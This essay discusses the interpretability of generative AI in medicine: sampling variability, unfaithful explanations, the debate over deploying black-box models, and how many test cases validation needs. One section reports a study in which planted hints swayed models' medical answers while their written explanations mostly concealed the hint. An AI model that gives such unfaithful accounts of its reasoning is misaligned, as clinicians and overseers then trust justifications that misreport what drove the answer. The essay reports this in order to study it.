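# Interpretability of generative models in safety-critical healthcare: why black-box predictors are hard to trust and verify

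## Generative models in medicine and what it means to explain one

A generative model learns a probability distribution from a large body of examples and samples from it to produce new text, images or sequences of events. The most familiar kind is the large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model acts as a generative predictor when its output serves as a diagnosis, a forecast or a recommendation about a patient. People call such a system a black box because anyone can see its input and output, but usually nobody, including the developer, can say why a particular patient's summary led to a particular diagnosis.

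Generative models have four main uses in medicine. The first is diagnostic advice, where a doctor or patient describes a case and the model returns likely diseases. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) compared ten frontier models on hospital cases, and a jury of three language models rated the ward's own diagnoses weakest. The second is note writing, where a model drafts discharge summaries or replies to patients' messages for a clinician to edit and sign. The third is radiology, where a model turns an X-ray or scan into a draft report of the findings. The fourth is forecasting, where models such as Delphi-2M treat a person's past diagnoses as a sequence and continue it to estimate which illnesses will come next.

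### How a language model arrives at a diagnosis

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, the network computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it out. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating until the answer is complete. Operators often discard unlikely tokens before the draw. In their study of the repeatability and reproducibility of language models, Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) kept only the 30 most likely tokens at each step.

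The probability of a whole answer $x$ is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The same formula applies to models that build a medical image piece by piece, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*. Diffusion models, another common type of image generator, start from random noise and remove it in steps.

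Suppose a doctor enters this summary: a 58-year-old man has had breathlessness, pain on breathing in and a mild fever for two days, and had a knee replacement nine days ago. The model has written "The most likely diagnosis is" and must produce the next token. The probabilities below are invented and leave out the thousands of other tokens in a real vocabulary.

| Next token | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
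|---|---|---|
| pulmonary | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| pneumonia | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| pericarditis | 0.15 | 0.05 |

On the first run, the model samples "pulmonary". The next token is almost certain to be "embolism", a blood clot in the lung, and the answer recommends a scan of the lung arteries. On the second run, with the same model, summary and settings, it samples "pneumonia", and the answer recommends antibiotics. With these numbers, two runs at temperature 1 would begin with different diseases 58.5 per cent of the time. Halving the temperature would reduce that only to about 42 per cent.

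The rest of each answer depends on which diagnosis was drawn. After "pulmonary embolism", a sentence starting with "because" will probably cite the knee operation, and after "pneumonia" it will probably cite the fever. Both explanations are medically sensible, but neither mentions the random draw that led to the different answers. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* describes more generally how one token part-way through can change the meaning of the text that follows. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the draw that changes the diagnosis can happen earlier, during the reasoning.

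A generative model can give different recommendations when asked the same clinical question more than once. In spring 2025, Landon, Savage and colleagues asked six models about four hospital decisions, five times each, for *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* (2025). When asked whether to transfuse a heart-failure patient whose haemoglobin had dropped just below the usual threshold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 each gave the minority answer in two of their five runs. Only OpenEvidence, a model specialised in medical literature, gave the same recommendation every time on all four questions.

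Newer models appear more consistent. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to choose between two defensible options in 50 ethical dilemmas, ten times each at temperature 1. Eleven of the twelve made the same choice every time in the typical case, although the 25 physicians who answered the same questions often disagreed with one another. These were forced choices about values, so the result may not carry over to open-ended diagnosis, but it does show that random sampling need not produce random decisions. If a model puts 99 per cent of its probability on one option, its decision will hardly vary between runs, even though its wording will.

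A model's answers can also be consistent but wrong. Shyr and colleagues ran each of 608 cases 100 times for every combination of model and prompt, and found no correlation between repeatability and diagnostic accuracy.

A generative model can return different text for the same input even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the output at this setting as deterministic "at least theoretically", but a server that handles many users at once groups their requests, which slightly alters the rounding in the arithmetic. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) repeated identical calls at temperature zero while the server handled other traffic, and four of twelve test conditions returned more than one version of the text. Without the other traffic, every matching condition returned a single version.

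By contrast, a classifier, the older and still common kind of medical prediction model, takes a fixed set of inputs and returns one score. For example, it might use age, heart rate and recent surgery to give a risk score of 0.31 for pulmonary embolism. The same inputs give the same score, and researchers can compare the scores of thousands of patients with what later happened to them. A classifier can also be a black box, but its score has a clear intended meaning. The 0.55 in the table is the generative model's probability for the next word, not the patient's probability of having a clot, and the model could have named the same disease with a different opening word, such as "venous" or "PE". A written answer also makes several claims at once (the disease, the reason, the test to order, perhaps a dose), and any of them can be wrong while the others are right.

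### What makes a setting safety-critical

A setting is safety-critical when a failure can kill or seriously injure someone. In medicine, this depends more on how a model is used than on the model itself, since the same language model can draft an appointment letter or suggest a diagnosis. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025), in *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*, rank uses of language models by risk. Documentation and discharge summaries carry the lowest risk, followed by material for patients, recommendations that a clinician oversees, and, at the highest risk, triage and treatment suggestions made without a clinician.

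The ranking is a reasonable start, but the low rating for paperwork assumes that somebody reads it. A discharge summary with the wrong dose of a blood thinner can do as much damage as a wrong diagnosis if the family doctor copies the dose into the next prescription. The risk therefore depends on both how much harm an error would cause and how likely someone is to catch it in time. Patients who consult a chatbot at home have no clinician to catch its errors.

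### Complexity and secrecy

People may be unable to see the reasons for a model's output because the model is too complicated for anyone to follow, or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin (2019) drew this distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* and noted that either can occur without the other. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Its formula is a trade secret, but the evidence suggests that it is not very complicated.

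MedGemma, a medical language model from Google, is roughly the reverse case. Anyone can download its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. A hospital's engineers could inspect every weight and still not know why the model output "pneumonia". Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar remark in *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare* that writing down a neural network's whole computation does not make it interpretable. Developers are in the same position. Anthropic has complete access to its own Claude models, but wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it did not understand how they do most of what they do.

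A hospital that buys access to a closed commercial model faces both secrecy and complexity. The vendor keeps the training data and weights secret, and may replace the model without users noticing. A law or a contract could change that, but only research into how the model works, or the choice of a simpler model, can reduce the complexity.

### Interpretability, faithfulness and plausibility

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. Imrie and colleagues define it as how far a person can understand the cause of a prediction. Rudin argues that no single definition can suit every field, because what helps people understand a model differs between fields. She adds that an interpretable model usually has a restricted form, such as a short list of rules that a doctor could work through by hand. No large language model has such a form. Some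 writers use "explainability" as a synonym for interpretability, while others use it only for explanations produced after the model's output.

That second sort is called a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method or step supplies once the model exists. Imrie and colleagues distinguish five kinds. Feature attribution scores each part of the input, and for the breathless man it might give the knee replacement a high score and the fever a low one. An example-based explanation shows earlier patients whom the model treats as similar to him. A concept-based explanation tests whether the model's internal activity reflects a medical idea that the user has specified, such as "recent immobility". A model-based explanation approximates the black box with something simpler, such as a few if-then rules. A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change in the input that would alter the output.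 For example, removing the operation might change the answer to pneumonia.

Language models can also explain their answers on request, and this is the kind of explanation most clinicians will see. An explanation can influence the answer only if the model writes it first, because the model generates the answer from the preceding text. In either case, *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the model produces the explanation by the same next-token prediction as the rest of its output, and that asking for an explanation does not guarantee that it describes the model accurately.

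An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reports what determined the model's output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers had been conflating the two, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case because people will believe it and act on it. They also argued that human judges cannot rate faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. A panel of doctors judging whether an explanation is sensible is therefore measuring only its plausibility.

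In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered between 86 and 92 per cent correctly. They then added a hint to each question stating that a particular wrong option was correct. ChatGPT chose that option 74 per cent of the time, Claude 80 per cent and Gemini 85 per cent. Since the models had answered most of the questions correctly without the hint, it must have caused most of the errors. Yet the explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude's mentioned it in only about half of the cases. The reader received a medical argument for an answer that had come from the hint. Few doctors would type in such a hint, but a referral letter that names the wrong suspected disease is similar.

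Faithfulness comes in degrees, since an explanation short enough to read must leave something out. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) gives an example of a partly faithful explanation. GPT-4o-mini was given a question about a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. It predicted a low level of parathyroid hormone and cited five reasons. The researchers then removed the cited items from the question one at a time. The answer changed for three of the five, including the heart defect, but not for the jaw or the palate, which the model had listed first.

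Even this simple test can be misread. If either of two findings would be enough for the diagnosis, removing one changes nothing, even though both may have contributed. The answer can also change because of sampling alone. Researchers cannot directly observe the process that an explanation is meant to describe, so they rely on indirect tests that can disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

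### Three users and their needs

Imrie and colleagues list five groups that need explanations: developers, medical researchers, regulators, clinicians and patients. Three of these groups carry most of the responsibility for safety, and they need different things from an explanation.

The clinician has a few minutes to check one output, the answer "pneumonia" for the breathless man in front of her. Unlike the model, she can examine him, read his chart and order a scan. Anything that exposes a mistake quickly helps her, such as a pointer to the line in his record that mentions the operation, or a link to the relevant guideline. Such a source can be useful even if it played no part in producing the answer, because she can judge the evidence herself. A fluent paragraph of reasons that she cannot check is less useful, and may only make her more confident in the answer.

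The engineer must find and repair faults. If the model tends to overlook recent surgery, he needs to know what in the training data or the network causes this, and whether a repair will work for patients he has not tested it on. He also looks for shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training data but have no medical bearing on it. Faithfulness matters most here, since he would repair the wrong thing if he relied on a plausible but false explanation. He can examine thousands of cases, and he can look inside the model if his employer built it or the weights are open.

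To verify a system, the regulator must decide from evidence whether it is reliable enough for a specified task and group of patients. A single output can't show this, so the regulator needs to know how often the system misses a clot, in which patients, and what happens after the vendor updates it. Imrie and colleagues think explanations can help here too, for example by showing which variables a model relies on or where a bias comes from. But a regulator could in principle approve a system based on its record even if nobody understands how it works, much as doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism is unknown.

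## The argument over whether a medical model must be understood before use

A regulator who approves a model on its record alone has decided that nobody needs to understand it. Many doctors, philosophers and computer scientists think this is a mistake in medicine. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone must be able to catch a model's errors before they harm a patient.
2. Someone must answer for each decision about a patient.
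3. Doctors owe patients reasons for their treatment.
4. Nobody can catch the errors, answer for the decision or give the reasons without understanding how the model arrived at its output.
5. Therefore, nobody should use a model for decisions about patients unless the people responsible understand it.

Few people dispute the first three premises. The disagreement is over the fourth, which combines claims about errors, responsibility and reasons. Some of these claims could be true and others false.

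Supporters of requiring understanding point to faults that stay hidden until someone looks inside the model, such as a pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. They also point to disagreements, as when a doctor thinks a breathless man has pneumonia but the model's answer is a clot. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) lists this "reconciliation problem" among the ethical problems of black boxes, because a doctor who cannot see the model's reasons has no rational way to settle the disagreement. Supporters also argue that a doctor who followed a wrong answer should be able to say why, and "the computer recommended it" sounds like an excuse. Their argument about giving patients reasons rests on a premise that *Beyond Explainability* (Hackstadt, 2026) states bluntly, that a patient cannot give fully informed consent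 if the clinician cannot explain how the model reached its prediction.

The argument depends largely on what "understand" means. It could mean following the whole computation, which nobody can do for a large language model. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (2025) requires only that physicians can reconstruct which factors were crucial to an output. In a still weaker sense, physicians understand a model if they know how often it fails and in which patients. Almost everyone, including people who defend black boxes, agrees that physicians must understand a model in this sense before using it.

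### Models that are interpretable from the start

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should build models that need no separate explanation instead of trying to explain black boxes. She argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model's computation completely would be the model, and nobody would need the original.

Rudin rejects as a myth the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, at least where the data are structured tables with meaningful entries, such as age or number of previous admissions. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again. She also compares COMPAS, the reoffending score mentioned earlier, which needs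 more than 130 inputs, with a list of three rules that uses only age, sex and past offences. The two were about equally accurate on data from one Florida county.

An algorithm found the three rules by solving a problem of this kind:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left( \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq y_i] + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f) \right)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is a family of readable models, such as lists of if-then rules. The first term is the share of training cases that the model $f$ gets wrong, and the second penalizes length. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error by at least one percentage point.

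Users of a short model can also see which factors it leaves out. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current offence, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A doctor who can see that a risk score has no entry for recent surgery knows to allow for it herself. With a black box, she cannot tell whether the score already includes the surgery.

The accuracy claim is much less certain for text generation, where neither term of the formula has an obvious counterpart. A discharge summary has many acceptable versions, so there is no single $y_i$ to compare it with, and nobody has a short list of rules that can generate one. Rudin argues that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy, but her examples are classifiers.

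More recent defences of interpretability by design have the same limit. In *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, Bektaş and Gönen (2025) mainly use examples of survival and risk models, which return a number. They value generative AI mostly as a way to create synthetic patient data that hospitals can share. They describe a model that predicts tumour volume from gene activity. It compares patients separately on each biological pathway and learns a weight for each comparison, so the weights show which pathways matter. It was at least as accurate as random forests, a common black-box method, and used far fewer features. They also recommend models that justify a prediction by showing similar earlier patients.

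Rudin's argument still matters for generative predictors because many of the questions people ask them have structured answers. One such question is whether the breathless man has a clot. Doctors already have a transparent tool for it, the Wells score, a seven-item checklist that gives 1.5 points for surgery in the past four weeks. A language model could fill in the checklist from the notes, and a formula could then calculate the score. The model might still misread the notes, but the doctor could check seven items against the chart in a minute.

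Rudin suggests testing this case by case, under a rule that no one could deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. A weaker version would only require developers to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Neither version would stop a hospital from using a language model to draft letters, since no interpretable model can do this. But the ban would apply to a language model that forecasts clots unless it beat the checklist, while the weaker version would only require the developer to report the checklist's accuracy.

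### Medicines that nobody could explain

In 2019, the philosopher Alex London argued that medicine has never met the standard of understanding that critics want to impose on machines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and it remains uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Evidence that these drugs worked justified their use. London adds that trust in explanations has hurt patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

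London concludes from this that validated accuracy should count for more than explainability. Choosing a transparent model that misses three more clots per thousand patients than an opaque one would put those three patients at risk for the sake of transparency. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the loss. But his standard for validation is demanding, and a high score on a medical exam would fall far short of it. He wants developers to test a system on the specific task it will perform, compare it with existing care in prospective trials, and keep auditing it afterwards.

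Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, accept that the comparison with drugs defeats the case for a total ban on opaque systems. But they deny that the more accurate model always produces healthier patients, since a doctor decides how to use its output. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results, and they do so more when the algorithm seems opaque.

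A simple calculation shows how this could reverse London's conclusion. Suppose doctors follow a model in a share $h$ of cases, regardless of whether it is right, and otherwise rely on their own judgement. If the model is right with probability $a$ and the doctors with probability $d$, the share of correct decisions is

$$h\,a + (1-h)\,d.$$

In an invented example, doctors are right 80 per cent of the time on their own. If an opaque model is right 92 per cent of the time but doctors follow it in only half of cases, 86 per cent of decisions are correct. If a transparent model is right 88 per cent of the time and doctors follow it in 90 per cent of cases, 87.2 per cent are correct. The transparent model loses this advantage if doctors follow the opaque one in 70 per cent of cases, because 88.4 per cent of decisions are then correct. London could also reply that his trials would detect the problem,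 since they measure what happens to patients when doctors use the system.

The drug comparison has other weaknesses. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) point out that medicine demands different levels of understanding for different tools. Anyone can take an aspirin, but only trained specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because it can fail in ways the operator has to control. Cinà and colleagues also argue that not knowing how a drug works is a reason to find out, and does not justify accepting the same ignorance about medical models.

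The biggest difference between drugs and generative models is that the models change. Aspirin is the same molecule this year as last year, so an old trial is still evidence about the tablets doctors prescribe today. A new version of a language model has different weights, and a vendor can install it overnight, leaving the hospital with trial results for a system it no longer has. The hospital could insist on a frozen version and treat every update like a new drug. That would make the comparison with drugs valid again, but the hospital would have to choose between repeating trials and keeping an outdated model.

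Understanding how a medical product works can sometimes reduce the need for new trials. Manufacturers change the strains in the seasonal flu vaccine without running a new efficacy trial each year, partly because scientists know a good deal about how the vaccine produces immunity. Nobody yet understands language models well enough to apply trial results from one version to the next in this way.

An AI system may also lose its reliability when the input data change, as Cinà and colleagues note. Drugs, too, reach patients unlike those in the trials, as London observes, so the difference is one of degree. But a drug has an approved dose and a list of conditions it treats, whereas a general-purpose language model accepts any text, including a referral letter in another language, a pasted table of blood results, or a question about a disease that appeared after training. The comparison with drugs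 therefore works well for a fixed model with one task and a narrow set of inputs, but it offers little support for a general assistant that doctors use for any task that arises.

### Explanations supplied after the fact

Post-hoc explanations are meant to give reasons for a black box's outputs while keeping its accuracy. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current methods offer false hope for individual decisions. As Cinà and colleagues report the argument, explanations can help people examine a model's behaviour across many cases, but not judge a single one. Users often cannot tell whether the explanation of one output is sensible, and fall back on intuition.

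Heat maps colour the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output, but they don't show what in those parts influenced it. If the map lights up the lower left lung, a doctor who sees a shadow there will assume that the model responded to the shadow, when it may have responded to something else in the same patch. Rudin gives an example in which the map of the evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks almost identical to the map for a flute.

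Cinà and colleagues reply that this objection applies mainly to images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself, whereas each entry in a patient's record has a clear meaning. If an explanation highlights glucose and body mass index, a clinician may be able to judge whether the output is sensible, and can report suspicious cases to the people who maintain the system.

Cinà and colleagues' reply supports feature attribution on records much more than it supports the reasons a chatbot writes. The reply concerns feature attribution, whereas a language model's written reasons are more output from the model. Like an entry in a record, the phrase "recent knee replacement" in generated text is clear to every doctor, but its clarity does not show that it influenced the model's answer. In the experiment with planted hints described earlier, the written reasons were clear but usually omitted the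 real cause.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues argued in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that regulators should not require post-hoc explanations. They meant explanations from a second, simpler algorithm that imitates the black box's outputs. They called the result "ersatz understanding", because users think they know how the model works when they know only how the imitation works. A tiny change in the input, such as a few pixels, can also produce a very different explanation. When something goes wrong, an investigator may have to piece together partial explanations of several black boxes, which can hide the source of the mistake.

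They would prefer well-designed clinical trials, at least for the riskier devices, and tools that let users vary the input and see how the output changes. Varying the input suits language models well, because a doctor can delete the knee replacement from the summary and ask again. She would have to repeat each version several times, though, to be sure that a change in the answer did not come from random sampling.

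Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about who gets a scarce resource. If a hospital has too few dialysis machines and allocates them by predicted kidney damage, they would use an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires clear rules set in advance. Price (2025) makes a similar distinction in *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations*, arguing that procedural justice requires real understanding, but that better performance might justify giving up that understanding in many medical systems.

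Hatherley and colleagues (2025) give the best reply to Babic and colleagues. They concede that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, but argue that they can still be useful. Human experts also give reasons that do not match the process behind their judgements, and doctors rely on those reasons anyway. An approximation can help users predict how a change in the input will affect the output, and it can improve decisions. In one experiment they cite, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI's output came with a heat map than when it came without one. But they also cite studies in which explanations increased automation bias or worsened the combined performance of people and machine.

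The comparison with human experts is only partly convincing, and a footnote in the same paper shows why. It describes a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of money when his real worry is what the change would do to his own job. The lack of money may be a good justification, but he will still refuse if the money turns up. A model's unfaithful reasons have the same defect. Suppose a model answers "pneumonia" and cites the patient's fever, and the nurse finds that the thermometer was broken. The doctor would expect the diagnosis to change, but it will not if the fever never influenced the output.

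Even so, a justification can be useful to someone who can check it. Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu, in *Three observations about justifying AI*, describe a two-part system in which a black box makes the decision and another algorithm produces a medical justification for it. A chatbot does both jobs with one model. If it recommends a lung scan and cites the patient's operation nine days earlier, the doctor can confirm the date in the chart and knows from her training that surgery raises the risk of clots. She then has a good reason to order the scan, whatever went on inside the model, but she has learnt nothing about whether its next answer will be right.

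### Trust based on reliability

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, doubt that transparency could justify trust by itself. If a second algorithm reveals the workings of the first, the user needs a reason to believe the second, and it may be just as opaque. They propose "computational reliabilism" instead. On this view, a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The process must also be good rather than lucky:

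$$P(\text{next results trustworthy} \mid \text{reliable process}) > P(\text{next results trustworthy} \mid \text{unreliable process, lucky so far})$$

Four indicators provide evidence that a model is reliable: tests against known solutions and experimental data, checks that results are not an artefact of the model's assumptions, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert judgement. For example, staff may trust a system that calculates chemotherapy doses because it does well on these indicators, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

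The account fits a dose calculator better than a chatbot. The calculator performs one process, and a hospital can count how often it succeeds. For a language model, someone must first decide what the process is. It could be "answering medical questions", "diagnosing breathlessness" or "diagnosing breathlessness after surgery from a two-line summary", and the model may be reliable at one and poor at another. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it affects every theory that bases justification on reliable processes. Each new version of the model also restarts the history of use, at least in part. Durán and Jongsma say that the indicators, which come from work on computer simulations, need adjusting for medical AI. They add transparency to the indicators and at one point call it necessary, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the theory does not require it.

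Durán and Jongsma do not think that a reliable result settles what to do. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because of the drugs' side effects. Both groups put safety first. Choosing between them requires judgement, so Durán and Jongsma want a physician to make the decision and answer for it.

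Critics object that nobody can answer for a machine they do not understand. Defenders of opaque models reply that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners without fully knowing how they work. The reply is partly right, but other people do understand MRI scanners, and doctors can rely on their knowledge of how the machines fail. With a language model, even the developer lacks much of that knowledge. In *Putting explainable AI in context*, Theunissen and Browning (2022) propose to supply some of what is missing through "institutional explanations", which tell clinicians how the developers designed the system, what they did to avoid bias and why anyone should trust them. This would divide moral responsibility, which is a separate question from legal liability, more fairly, since a doctor could answer for her choice to rely on the output and the developer for the claims that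 led her to do so.

The arrangement assumes that a doctor is involved. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed the published arguments on both sides in 2025 and found the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against every medical system that lacks an explanation. A patient who consults a chatbot alone is closer to the autonomous case, because nobody with medical training has taken responsibility for the decision.

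Durán and Jongsma think Hackstadt's premise is wrong about what doctors owe patients. To choose a treatment, the man with the suspected clot needs to know the options, their risks and what each would mean for his life. A doctor can tell him this without describing a neural network, just as she can prescribe lithium without explaining how it works. Some critics fear that an algorithm will rank treatments by length of life when the patient cares more about avoiding pain. Durán and Jongsma answer that the problem is the lack of choice, and that a system should offer several options with their side effects.

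That answer is good if someone knows how the system ranks the options. When language models faced the ethical dilemmas described earlier, nearly every model made the same choice each time it was run, even where physicians disagreed. A model can thus consistently favour one set of values without anyone having disclosed it, and the order or wording of a list of options may reflect that preference. Patients have a fair claim to know about this preference, and repeated testing can reveal it without anyone having to explain the particular answers they received.

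### Which disputed premises are open to test

Some of the disagreement is about values. No experiment can show how much accuracy a hospital should give up to allocate dialysis machines fairly, what a patient is entitled to hear, or who should be held responsible for a mistake.

Researchers can test the other disputed premises. To test Rudin's claim that accuracy need not suffer, they can run an interpretable model and a generative predictor on the same patients, one task at a time. London's position requires that a model's validated performance still hold after an update and on unfamiliar inputs, which hospitals can check by repeating the tests. The charge of ersatz understanding assumes that explanations misreport what determined the output, and researchers can check this by changing the factors an explanation cites and seeing whether the output changes. Experiments in which the model is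 sometimes wrong could show whether explanations help doctors catch errors or only make them more willing to agree. They could also show whether doctors ignore good advice because they cannot see where it came from.

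## What testing outputs can and cannot verify

If good test results can justify trusting a model without understanding it, someone has to decide how many cases the test must include. Suppose a hospital wants a model to suggest diagnoses for breathless patients and will accept a fatal error, such as sending home someone with a blood clot, at most once in 10,000 cases. Nobody can see why the model gives its answers, so the hospital runs it on cases with known outcomes and counts the fatal errors.

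### How many faultless cases are enough

Let $p$ be the unknown probability of a fatal error on a randomly chosen patient. If the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no error in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The hospital wants the value of $p$ at which a faultless test would be a 5 per cent fluke:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

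$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The statistical rule of three estimates an upper limit on the failure rate of a model that makes no errors in testing. After $n$ faultless cases, a hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about $3/n$, meaning that a model with a higher rate would have passed the test less than 5 per cent of the time.

For a limit of one fatal error in 10,000 cases, the hospital needs about 30,000 cases without one. If one fatal error turns up, it needs about 47,000 cases in all. A model must also be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. With a true rate of one in 20,000, half the limit, it would get through 30,000 cases without a fatal error only 22 per cent of the time.

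The bound applies to the error rate averaged over all test patients, which can hide a group for whom the model is dangerous. Suppose the model makes fatal errors only in patients who have had recent surgery, at a rate of one in 1,000. If these patients make up 1 per cent of the test cases, the overall rate is one in 100,000 and the model will probably pass. On an orthopaedic ward where half of the patients have had recent surgery, the same model would make a fatal error in one of every 2,000 cases, five times the limit.

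The hospital could protect itself by requiring the bound to hold in each group of patients separately. With ten groups, it would need 300,000 error-free cases. Dividing the original 30,000 equally would leave 3,000 per group, enough only for a bound of one in 1,000. Small groups also take a long time to test. If a group makes up 1 per cent of admissions, the hospital would need three million admissions to collect 30,000 cases from it.

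| Failure rate to rule out | Faultless cases, all patients together | Faultless cases, ten groups separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

Testing alone can support modest claims about a fixed model with a narrow task. A single hospital could observe three hundred cases without an error, and if doctors miss several clots in every hundred, a few thousand cases may be enough to show that the model misses fewer. Rare fatal errors are much harder to rule out, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts that exhaustive testing may be impractical.

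The bound no longer applies after an update, because the equation does not relate the new version's failure rate to the old one's. The hospital must therefore count failures again. Understanding the model could at least reduce the number of test cases each version needs. If engineers could show that the model handles all ten groups in the same way, the hospital could pool the cases and would need 30,000 instead of 300,000. It cannot justify pooling them if the model is a black box.

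### Free text, variable answers and the cost of grading

A classifier with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million possible inputs, and a computer can test them all. A language model accepts any text, so it can only be tested on a sample, and a fair sample must cover both the patients and the ways people write about them. A breathless man's case could appear as a terse ward note, a dictated letter or his own worried message. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, cite a study in which paraphrasing benchmark questions significantly lowered the scores of 34 models. The effect varies a lot between models. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), one kind of change to the prompt altered 15 to 38 per cent of Mistral-7B's answers, depending on the task, but only 5 to 11 per cent of the answers from Llama 3.1-8B, another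 small model.

People also access the same model in different ways. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 through the ChatGPT website and through the programming interface that most researchers use for tests. The model asked for more information in 76 per cent of its answers on the website and 54 per cent through the programming interface. With GPT-5.4 the difference reversed, to 52 per cent on the website and 77 per cent through the interface. The medical content differed much less, but a hospital would still be wise to test the exact product its staff will use.

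A model can also pass a case once and fail it the next time, because the software samples each answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on non-medical questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, and the questions came in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, on four out of four tries, and on all 16 tries when it answers each variant in a group four times.

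| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on a single try but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right on all 16 tries. These figures overstate how unreliable the models are in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. If every try failed independently, a model that is right 97.8 per cent of the time would get all 16 right only 70 per cent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than that because its errors were concentrated on a few questions, which it got wrong almost every time.

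The same study illustrates the rule of three. Most of the models solved at least one question in each of the 136 groups, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for that perfect score extends down to 97.3 per cent.

Models' answers to medical questions can be consistent. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), both models' answers kept much the same meaning over 30 runs of each of 15 questions about bird flu, and when the question was worded in five different ways. Consistency like this means that testing needs fewer repeats, but it doesn't show whether the answers are right.

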